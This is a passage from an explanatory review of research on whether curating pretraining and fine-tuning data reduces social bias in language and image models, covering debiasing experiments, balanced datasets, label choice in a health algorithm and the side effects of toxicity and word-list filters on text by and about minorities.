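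But noise removed only 40% of the gender preference in OLMo 2. The model still favored the stereotyped sentence when it had little information about which group the sentence described. Some of that information may have survived the noise, but part of the StereoSet preference probably has nothing to do with groups. For example, a model may favor "lazy" over "diligent" because "lazy" is a more common word.

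Yahia and colleagues present evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't remove these preferences. This doesn't establish their broader conclusion that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining, because they didn't test any post-training method designed to reduce bias. The pretraining recipes weren't designed to reduce bias either, and most had little effect on the preferences, so the same reasoning would count against pretraining. A bias that arises in pretraining may still be easier to remove later.

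Sentence probabilities can also miss changes in how a model answers questions. Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, which uses multiple-choice questions, but the OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. A model that keeps choosing "B" gets a bias score near zero regardless of what it has learned about groups.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied where cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, come from. One example is the framing effect, in which a treatment with a "90% survival rate" sounds better than one with a "10% mortality rate". They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

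To test whether biases come from pretraining or from instruction data, Itzhak and colleagues grouped models by pretrained base and then by instruction data, and measured how similar the bias scores were within each group. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each model resembles its own group more than the other group. Grouping by pretrained base gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

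Pretraining therefore explained more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is low, so even when models are grouped by their pretrained base, the groups overlap a great deal. Fine-tuning also greatly affected how strong a bias was. On one test of whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is, both pretrained models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most models were still biased in the direction associated with their base.

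These experiments can't show that pretraining data is responsible. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, size and training method, and the researchers could not afford to pretrain one model on several corpora. Most of the 32 biases are unrelated to social groups.

### Edits aimed at bias

Other researchers have rewritten a corpus specifically to reduce bias and then trained a model on it. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, had 524 crowdworkers rewrite short texts to change the gender, race or age of a person in them. They used the resulting 98,583 pairs of texts to train a model, called a perturber, to do the rewriting. It makes a change consistently throughout a passage, so Queen Victoria and her mother become King Victor and his mother. A rule-based program tested for comparison turned "her friends cheek" into "him friends cheek".

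They ran the perturber over the training data of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. In each 256-token chunk, it picked one demographic word at random and changed it, along with any words that depended on it, to refer to a randomly chosen group. The amount of data stayed the same. They then trained two versions of a model called FairBERTa on the altered text, one with 16 gigabytes and the other with 160.

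| Test | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 40.6 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 19.9 |
| HolisticBias, race | 28.4 | 27.6 | 27.3 | 23.8 |
| HolisticBias, age | 36.4 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| WEAT/SEAT | 60.0 | 36.7 | 53.5 | 40.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 55.0 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 53.9 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
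| CrowS-Pairs, age | 66.7 | 63.2 | 50.6 | 63.2 |

The HolisticBias score is the percentage of pairs of group descriptions that the model treats significantly differently in otherwise identical sentences. The WEAT/SEAT score is the percentage of tests that find a significant link between groups and traits in the model's internal representations. Lower is better for both. The target for CrowS-Pairs is 50.

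The gender scores improved on every test, most clearly in the 16-gigabyte models. The CrowS-Pairs results for race and age were mixed, and one age score moved from almost exactly 50 to 63.2. Qian and colleagues suggest that the perturber can't handle all the ways writers convey age, such as "I was born 25 years ago". The rewriting didn't make the smaller model less capable. Its average on a set of language tasks was 83.3, the same as RoBERTa's.

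Each of these models took 500,000 training steps on 256 graphics processors. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, looked for a way to run such experiments with less computation. BabyLMs are models from a competition that limits the training text to about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The BabyLM they used fills in blanks, as BERT does, but takes about 30 processor-hours to train instead of more than 500. Its bias score is the average of its CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores.

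The model took little compute to train, so the researchers could include control runs. These matter because better language models tend to have higher bias scores, so an edit to the training data could lower the bias score simply by making the model worse at language. The correlation between language skill and bias was 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and 0.75 across 16 standard models.

Trhlik and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, adding gender-swapped copies of sentences to the corpus, which made it about 59% larger. As a control, they duplicated the same number of random sentences. They trained all the models for the same number of steps, so a larger corpus didn't mean more training. Swapping clearly reduced bias, while random duplication reduced it only a little, and both lowered language skill by a similar amount. The pattern held across four random seeds, which is good evidence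 that the balance between genders made the difference.

They ran a similar experiment on toxic language. Classifiers had flagged 3.39% of the corpus's sentences as toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced bias substantially and made the model slightly worse at language. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt its language skill about as much but reduced bias less.

Rewriting the toxic sentences with a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, reduced bias much less than deleting them. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the model added its own biases to the corpus. The instruction to keep each sentence's meaning may also have contributed, since a stereotype can survive in polite language.

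The toxicity results are less certain than the gender results, because Trhlik and colleagues report repeat runs with other random seeds only for gender swapping. The BabyLM corpus is also unusually toxic, so the same filter would have less to remove from cleaner text. The classifiers marked 3.12% of BabyLM's sentences as toxic, compared with 0.95% in a reconstruction of BERT's training corpus.

Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the perturbation experiment with Qian and colleagues' perturber, but limited it to gender and race because changing age produced more errors. The perturber altered about 85% of the passages and changed gender in nearly all of them. Bias fell further than with gender swapping, and language skill improved slightly. They say this closely reproduces the 2022 trends, but the two studies' tests only partly overlap. They didn't use HolisticBias or WEAT/SEAT, where the 2022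 gains were clearest, and CrowS-Pairs, which they did use, had given mixed results in 2022.

It is still uncertain whether a BabyLM is a good stand-in for a larger model. Trhlik and colleagues applied several existing debiasing methods to both BERT and their BabyLM, and found a correlation of 0.98 between the resulting changes in bias and performance. But they used canonical correlation, which weights the measures to make the correlation as high as possible, so a high value is easy to get when comparing only a few methods. They recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods and then testing those on larger models.

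### Balanced data for models that match images and text

For CLIP, the effect of balanced data depends on when in training the model gets it. In 2024, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models using the balancing method described earlier. Some trained on only the original data or only the balanced data, while others switched from one to the other after 10% or 90% of training.

To measure representation bias, the researchers tested each model on about 8,000 varied pictures from ImageNet and compared the average probabilities it gave to "man" and "woman". A model should favour neither when a picture contains no evidence of gender. The result depended heavily on the data used last in training, even when that was only the final 10%. A developer can therefore correct this kind of bias with a short period of fine-tuning on balanced data, but further training on unbalanced data would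 presumably undo the correction just as quickly.

Association bias, here the link between gender and occupation, changed gradually with the total time a model trained on balanced data. Whether that training came first or last made little difference. In models trained only on the original data, the bias grew with longer training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend using balanced data from the start.

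Balancing didn't significantly change how accurately the models told men from women, so it didn't reduce bias by making them unable to do this. Balancing also removed many pictures of people, which made the models better at classifying objects and worse at matching pictures with captions, a task in which people appear more often.

That drawback disappeared in a later comparison, in which they trained SigLIP, a newer design, on ten billion better-matched pairs of images and captions. They showed the model a picture of a man and one of a woman, asked which person had a given occupation, and recorded the gap between how often it picked each gender. Balancing reduced the largest gap for any occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of pictures, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. The model also became slightly better at classification and at matching images with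 captions. But 72% to 88% of the gap remained, even though balancing was meant to remove the link between gender and occupation from the data.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compares 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Models whose developers had used sophisticated filters on the training data to improve performance tended to have stronger biased associations. The models also differed in size and design, so the filters may not be the cause.

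In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), by contrast, data filtered with a CLIP model led to lower representation bias than the baseline English data in all five comparisons. Scores ranged from 11 to 27 with the filter and from 28 to 36 without it. This finding is compatible with the previous one because representation bias can fall while association bias rises.

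### Why the experiments disagree

The main difference between these changes is whether they target the pattern that the test measures. If models learn stereotypes from words that appear together, changing the training data affects bias only as far as it changes those pairings. Gender swapping puts "he" beside "nurse" as often as "she". Removing Reddit leaves a huge amount of text by people who probably hold much the same stereotypes as Reddit's users. The strict educational filter may have had more effect because it changed the kind of writing the model was trained on.

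Scale could also explain part of the disagreement. The BabyLM corpus has 100 million words, while the DataDecide models trained on 100 billion tokens and the small OLMo 2 model on about four trillion. In the HolisticBias gender test, perturbation lowered the score by 16 points with 16 gigabytes of text but by only five with 160. But Qian and colleagues trained the smaller RoBERTa themselves and used the original published model for the larger comparison, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the difference. The SigLIP result suggests that balancing can still help after ten billion examples. Today's leading language models are much larger than any in these experiments.

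The language experiments also rely on intrinsic tests, which may favour targeted edits. The sentences in a CrowS-Pairs gender pair differ in much the same way as original and gender-swapped training text, so a model trained on swapped text has been trained on something similar to the test. It might still treat men and women differently when ranking job applicants. Trhlik and colleagues left out advanced tests of this kind because BabyLMs lack the necessary understanding of language and the world.

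## Does curating the data for one task reduce bias in that task?

A developer who builds or adapts a model for one purpose, such as sorting job applications, needs far less data than pretraining does, so they can feasibly curate all of it. The results have been mixed. Balancing the numbers of men and women in task data has often changed a model's behaviour very little. Removing the examples that cause errors and correcting what the model learns to predict both worked better in the cases below.

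### Fine-tuning on balanced text

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on gender-balanced versions of the Small Heap corpus. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. They used low-rank adaptation, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

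They also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of the original text, which still had its stereotypes and its surplus of men. This control matters because any further training changes a model, whether or not anyone has balanced the text. The results for the largest model were:

| Llama 3.1 8B | RedditBias (target 0) | CrowS-Pairs (target 50%) | BBQ, ambiguous (target 0) | HONEST (lower is better) | HellaSwag (higher is better) |
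|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −4.75 | 64.1% | 0.112 | 0.147 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned on unbalanced text | −1.16 | 60.3% | 0.016 | 0.124 | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned after simple swapping | −1.41 | 63.1% | 0.056 | 0.117 | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuned after context-aware swapping | −1.55 | 62.5% | 0.077 | 0.121 | 54.6% |

RedditBias tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to Reddit comments when they are about one group than when the same comments are about another. Its score is a t-value, the average difference divided by a measure of its uncertainty. HONEST measures how often a model completes sentences with hurtful words. HellaSwag tests general ability by having the model pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

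Most of the apparent benefit of balancing came from fine-tuning itself. Compared with the untouched model, fine-tuning on the balanced versions of the text shrank the RedditBias score by about 70%, but fine-tuning on the unbalanced text shrank it by 76%. The unbalanced text also gave better scores than either balanced version on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, and only slightly worse ones on HONEST.

Statisticians usually treat a t-value between about −2 and 2 as indistinguishable from zero. All the fine-tuned versions fall within that range, so they all pass RedditBias. Their order means little, and it doesn't show that stereotyped text reduces bias. The two smaller models scored −1.42 and −1.24 before any fine-tuning, so they had hardly any bias on this test for balanced data to remove.

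Fine-tuning on ordinary text may have lowered the bias scores by making the model worse at language, since Trhlik and colleagues found that weaker language models tend to have lower bias scores. The 8B model lost about six points on HellaSwag and the 1B model about three, while Qwen hardly changed. The unbalanced text lowered performance as much as the balanced text, so balancing can't be the reason for these losses, although Görge and colleagues connect them with a trade-off between fairness and performance. *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025) reports something similar for a Llama model, which forgot slightly more after fine-tuning on general text than on text chosen for a gender-debiasing experiment, though the choice of text made more difference with BERT.

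Görge and colleagues recommend always comparing three models: the model before fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on the original data and one fine-tuned on the debiased data. They note that many earlier studies left out the second. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses a similar control to test whether training on text with language errors changes bias. It includes a model fine-tuned on the same material without the errors, because fine-tuning has side effects of its own, such as shorter answers.

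### Overcorrection

Balanced text did have a distinct effect on a simpler test that Görge and colleagues wrote themselves. They gave each model the beginnings of 20 sentences, such as "The nurse is a", and had it complete each one 100 times. Ten of the sentences were about stereotypically female occupations and ten about stereotypically male ones. Converting their scores into percentages gives the female share of the completions:

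| Llama 3.1 8B | Female-stereotyped jobs | Male-stereotyped jobs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 71% | 21% | 50 |
| Fine-tuned on unbalanced text | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Fine-tuned after simple swapping | 85% | 64% | 21 |
| Fine-tuned after context-aware swapping | 74% | 47% | 27 |

After context-aware swapping, the model's completions of sentences about male-stereotyped jobs were split almost evenly between male and female, which was not the case after training on the unbalanced text. But its completions for female-stereotyped jobs became even more female. Görge and colleagues call this overcorrection, and it was worse in the smaller models. In Qwen, the same method raised the female share for these jobs from 78% to 95%.

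The gap between the two kinds of job, a measure of association bias, shrank by nearly half in the 8B model. But representation bias grew. Across all 20 jobs, the female share rose from about 46% to 61%, or to 74% with simple swapping, probably because the swapping changed men to women but never women to men. Görge and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data must target the biases a model already has. Here, that would have meant adding men to sentences about nursing as well as women to sentences about engineering.

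The small size of the fine-tuning dataset may also have limited the effect. It contained about 18.7 million tokens, far less than the models' pretraining data. Deleting stereotypes from such a small dataset gives a model few examples that contradict what it has already learned.

### A later result without the control

Parihar and colleagues reported better results in 2026 with a method in which a larger model rewrites gender-swapped sentences. They fine-tuned five small models on news commentary. BERT's stereotype score fell from 60.0% to 57.8% on StereoSet and from 58.0% to 53.4% on CrowS-Pairs. But they didn't fine-tune any model on the same commentary without swapping the gender words, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

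The researchers also compared their method with plain swapping, which is a fairer comparison because both involve fine-tuning on altered text. Plain swapping cut BERT's language-modelling score from 79.9 to 68.4, while rewriting the sentences avoided most of that damage, leaving the score at 78.7. Rewriting's advantage on bias was much smaller, at 0.8 points on StereoSet and 1.5 on CrowS-Pairs. When the researchers then trained BERT to recognise people's occupations from their biographies, the two methods left about the same gender bias.

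Training a model for a specific task can reduce its bias in that task. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral 7B showed gender bias when inferring people's emotions, and changing the prompt didn't help. After fine-tuning it for emotion recognition, the researchers found no statistically significant bias for any emotion, though they describe the bias as reduced only "to some extent".

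### What a pretrained model brings to the task

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) asked whether bias in a finished classifier comes from pretraining or from the task data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to identify a person's occupation from an online biography, using over 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. Separately, they fine-tuned it to decide whether a comment on a Wikipedia discussion page was toxic.

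For each occupation, they divided the classifier's success rate on biographies with "she" by its success rate on those with "he":

bias ratio = P(correct given occupation and "she") / P(correct given occupation and "he")

Steed and colleagues found that an occupation classifier built on RoBERTa was 1.3 times as likely to label male surgeons correctly as female ones. Recognising 78% of the men and 60% of the women, for example, would give that ratio. They then applied a debiasing algorithm to RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. The algorithm weakened the model's link between gender and occupation, but male surgeons still had the same advantage in the finished classifier. A version trained from random weights, without pretraining, had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

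The make-up of the task data predicted the bias much better than RoBERTa's original bias did. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio, while a large reduction in RoBERTa's original bias was associated with an increase of only 0.5%.

That seems to recommend balancing the task data, but when Steed and colleagues tried it, the bias stayed almost the same. They removed biographies with the more common pronoun in each occupation, and the pattern of bias before and after had a correlation of 0.94. Their explanation is that the share of women only stands in for other differences in the data. Deleting some of the male surgeons' biographies doesn't change how the remaining ones describe surgeons of either sex. (The biographies had already lost their pronouns, so the classifier was relying on other clues to gender, such as "mother".)

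The toxicity task showed that removing a subject from the task data can leave a pretrained model with what it learned about that subject earlier. Many toxic comments in the data used "gay" as an insult, and the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments containing the word. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned "gay" or any of 49 other identity terms. A model without pretraining then lost its original pattern of bias, but the pretrained model kept most of it, presumably because it had already learned the word as an insult from web text.

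These experiments cover one model, in English, on two classification tasks. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites a study of image models in which bias from pretraining did affect the finished model, but only when the fine-tuning data was scarce or itself biased.

### Balanced pictures and hidden clues

The same problem had appeared earlier in image classifiers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied two sets of pictures of people: COCO, with labels for objects, and imSitu, with labels for activities such as cooking. They measured how much the labels reveal about gender by training a separate program, the attacker, to guess from the labels alone whether a picture showed a man or a woman. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

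They then gave an attacker the predictions of a classifier trained on the pictures. If it guesses gender better from the predictions than from the true labels, the classifier has exaggerated the link between gender and the labels:

amplification = attacker's accuracy on predictions − attacker's accuracy on equally inaccurate labels

Classifiers make mistakes, which hide some of the link. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues added random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the predictions, which is what "equally inaccurate" refers to. F1 in the table measures how well the classifier performs.

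| Dataset | Pictures | Attacker's accuracy on labels | Attacker's accuracy on predictions | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 | 33.9 |

In the balanced versions, each label appeared about equally often with men and women, so the labels revealed almost nothing about gender. But the classifier's predictions still revealed a good deal about it, and amplification didn't fall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled proxies for gender. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, and appear more often with women across the whole collection, the classifier can treat children as a sign of cooking and predict cooking too often for women.

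Balancing did make the predictions in COCO less revealing, from 70.5% to 63.2%, although amplification stayed the same. The method may also overstate amplification, because the attacker was given the classifier's raw numerical scores but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and raw scores carry more information. But balancing discarded 73% of the COCO pictures, and F1 fell by 11 points.

### Removing the examples that cause errors

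Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a way to discard less training data. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, they look for the individual training examples that make a classifier fail on the group for which it is least accurate. They aim to raise its accuracy on that group, called worst-group accuracy.

The method rests on an approximation. For any test picture z, each training picture i gets a number τ that estimates how much it raises or lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer:

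confidence on z ≈ Σ τ(i, z), over all training pictures i

Finding τ exactly would mean retraining the classifier without each picture in turn. Jain and colleagues estimate it from gradients, which show how each picture pushes the classifier's weights during training. Roughly, a training picture helps a test picture if both push the weights in the same direction. The procedure is then:

1. Train a classifier on all the data and measure its average loss, a measure of error, for each group in a small validation set.
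2. Average τ over the validation pictures in each group, to see how much each training picture helps or harms that group.
3. Combine these averages into one score per training picture, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss.
4. Remove every training picture with a negative score and train again.

The score in step 3 is

score(i) = Σ over groups g of exp(loss of g) × τ(i, g) / Σ over groups g of exp(loss of g)

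Suppose there are only two groups, old women with a loss of 1.0 and old men with a loss of 0.2. Their weights are 0.69 and 0.31. A picture that lowers confidence on old women by 0.04 and raises it on old men by 0.02 scores 0.69 × (−0.04) + 0.31 × 0.02 ≈ −0.02, so it is removed.

Jain and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, which a classifier had to label as young or old. They made young women and old men four times as common as old women and young men, so the classifier could use gender as a shortcut. When trained on all 50,000 pictures, the classifier was 56.7% accurate on the group it labeled least accurately. Conventional balancing removed 30,000 pictures and raised that figure to 68.5%. The new method removed about 10,000 and raised it to 75.6%. Zewe appears to describe the same test in *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*, which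 says the method removed about 20,000 fewer examples than balancing.

Reweighting the groups, which keeps the dataset the same size, also reached 75.6%. The advantage of the MIT method is that it needs group labels only for the validation set, not for every training picture. A variant that needs no group labels, and infers the groups from patterns in τ, reached 76.0%. On a second task, recognising blond hair, the method scored 90.0% and conventional balancing 88.3%, so discarding the right pictures doesn't always make much difference to accuracy. The other two main tests, on birds and on pairs of sentences, didn't involve social groups.

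Many of the most harmful pictures had been mislabelled, such as faces with platinum blond hair labelled as grey-haired. Part of the gain may therefore come from cleaning up errors. The method also requires a lot of computation for its size, since the researchers trained 100 models on random halves of the data to estimate τ.

### Choosing what to predict

A dataset can have accurate labels for everyone and still produce a biased model if the labels record the wrong thing. A well-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The industry estimated that such tools covered roughly 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large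 academic hospital.

Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm didn't use race as an input.

This happened because the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing." Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care cost $1,801 a year less for Black patients than for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, as well as distrust and discrimination in the health system. The algorithm was fair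 as a predictor of cost. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Adding or reweighting patients by race would not have fixed this bias. Suppose that White patients with a certain set of illnesses cost $10,000 a year and equally ill Black patients cost $8,200. A million more records of Black patients would only make the algorithm's estimate of $8,200 more precise. A developer could in principle select records so that equally ill patients of both races cost the same, but that requires a measure of illness, which the algorithm could be trained to predict directly. Designing a dataset therefore involves choosing what to predict as much as choosing whom to include.

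Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the problem with a simulation. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have had this effect, but the simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which an algorithm can only forecast.

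To see what a new target would do, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three algorithms on the same patients, again without race as an input:

| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

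Changing the algorithm's target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it identified. The new algorithm was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so whether this is a loss depends on the programme's purpose.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but changed the label to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

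## What does filtering remove along with harmful text?

Curating data can reduce one bias and create another. A filter that targets abuse may also delete harmless text by or about minorities, which leaves a model less to learn from about those groups. Some researchers also doubt that developers should remove abusive text at all.

Making a model less toxic doesn't necessarily make it less biased, because toxicity and stereotyping are different problems. Toxic text is hateful, abusive or sexual, while a stereotype can be polite. Obscenities about a broken printer are toxic but don't stereotype anyone.

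### Text about minorities

C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages, excludes every page containing a word from a list originally used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the filter can remove health advice as well as pornography.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined 100,000 of the deleted pages. Only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters dealt with medicine, law and politics. Of the identity words they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to trigger a deletion. They read a sample of 50 deleted pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. Most of the pages did contain the kind of material C4's makers wanted to remove, but the list also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

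Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues included the same list in an audit published in June 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl. A guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts or answers while a system is in use and blocks some of them. The researchers identified whom each sentence mentioned by searching for words for genders and nationalities, and by looking up the gender and birthplace of named people in Wikidata, a public database.

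| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | List of mainly sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma | Toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | Abuse classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
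| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The C4 word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people. Its slurs are mostly racist or misogynist, and it lacks words associated with transgender people. A low flag rate can therefore mean that a filter misses insults aimed at a group.

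These percentages cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people in that set, not 76.8% of all sentences about them. A group with a higher published rate can therefore lose less text. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 1,000 about cisgender people, and at least one filter flags 100 of the first thousand and 200 of the second. At the published rates, the word list would flag about 77 sentences about transgender people and 97 about cisgender people. Still, when any filter flags a sentence about a transgender person, the sexual word list is usually one of the filters that flagged it.

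The most extreme result has the same weakness. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, and the word list flagged 99.3%. For other regions, Llama Guard flagged 26.2%. Because nearly all the sentences mentioning Central Americans were flagged, many of them seem to be very similar, perhaps because they came from pornographic sites.

A high flag rate also doesn't prove a filter is making mistakes, since some groups attract more abuse than others. To check, Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept came from a review praising a drag queen character who resembled the activist Sylvia Rivera.

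The share of wrong decisions is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and those are likely to be borderline cases. Two annotators also can't represent how different communities judge harm. These two gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance, because both kept most sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. The researchers don't break the 88.5% down by group, so it doesn't show whether filters make more mistakes about transgender people than about other people.

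The students also treated similar sentences differently. They wanted to remove 41 sentences for presenting sex workers as commodities but keep 22 others, including an escort agency's advert, because deleting them would make sex workers less visible. A filter would need a more precise rule to match both judgements.

The filters also missed some harmful text. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, MD-Judge put 2,948 in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals. Guardrails also raise a concern about political bias. All three guardrails flagged a sentence that the filters had not, which accused the Democrats of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. The students would have kept 54 sentences because those sentences expressed political viewpoints. A system that blocks such claims from one side more than the other is politically biased, but Stranisci and colleagues left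 political belief for later work.

### Text by minorities

Filters can also remove text because of the way its authors write. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier trained on tweets to sort web pages by dialect. The word list used to filter C4 had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

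*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 12 corpora and newer filters. It studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. Using the same classifier, the study found the variety in only 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, a large open corpus, and in at most 0.18% of documents in any of the corpora.

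Filtering explains only part of this scarcity. In C4, the word list reduced the share of African American Language from 0.11% to 0.07% of documents, so the corpus would contain very little of it even without the list.

Newer filters can have a similar effect without using a word list. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters that use models to judge a text's language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to keep White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia, than African American Language. FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational web pages, had the lowest share of African American Language, at 0.0009%. The share in FineWeb, a similar corpus without the educational filter, was about 30 times as high.

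In Yahia and colleagues' comparison, stereotype scores fell after strict educational filtering. But a developer who looked only at those scores might adopt such a filter without noticing that it removed nearly all the text in a minority's dialect.

The dialect figures depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to check a sample of the C4 texts it had selected. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to a mixture of dialect, song lyrics and spam, and the rate for ordinary writing by Black Americans could be quite different.

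Keeping more of this text would not always improve how a model portrays Black Americans. The speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found the dialect probably weren't written by native speakers, and that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Some of the 51% came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The share that reinforced stereotypes was higher in the version of C4 not filtered with the word list, so the list did remove some stereotyping along with the dialect. However, the speakers agreed little about which texts were stereotypical, so the exact share is unreliable.

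### Does removing toxic text help?

Even a filter that identified toxic text perfectly might not be worth using. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on text curated in different ways. For some of them, they started with a version of C4 that still contained the pages the word list would remove, scored each document for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, and deleted those above a threshold. For comparison, they also tried the word list and a reverse filter that deleted the least toxic documents.

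They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text. After fine-tuning, they tested how well it could detect toxic text and answer questions. The table shows the change compared with training on all the text:

| Documents deleted | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
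| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
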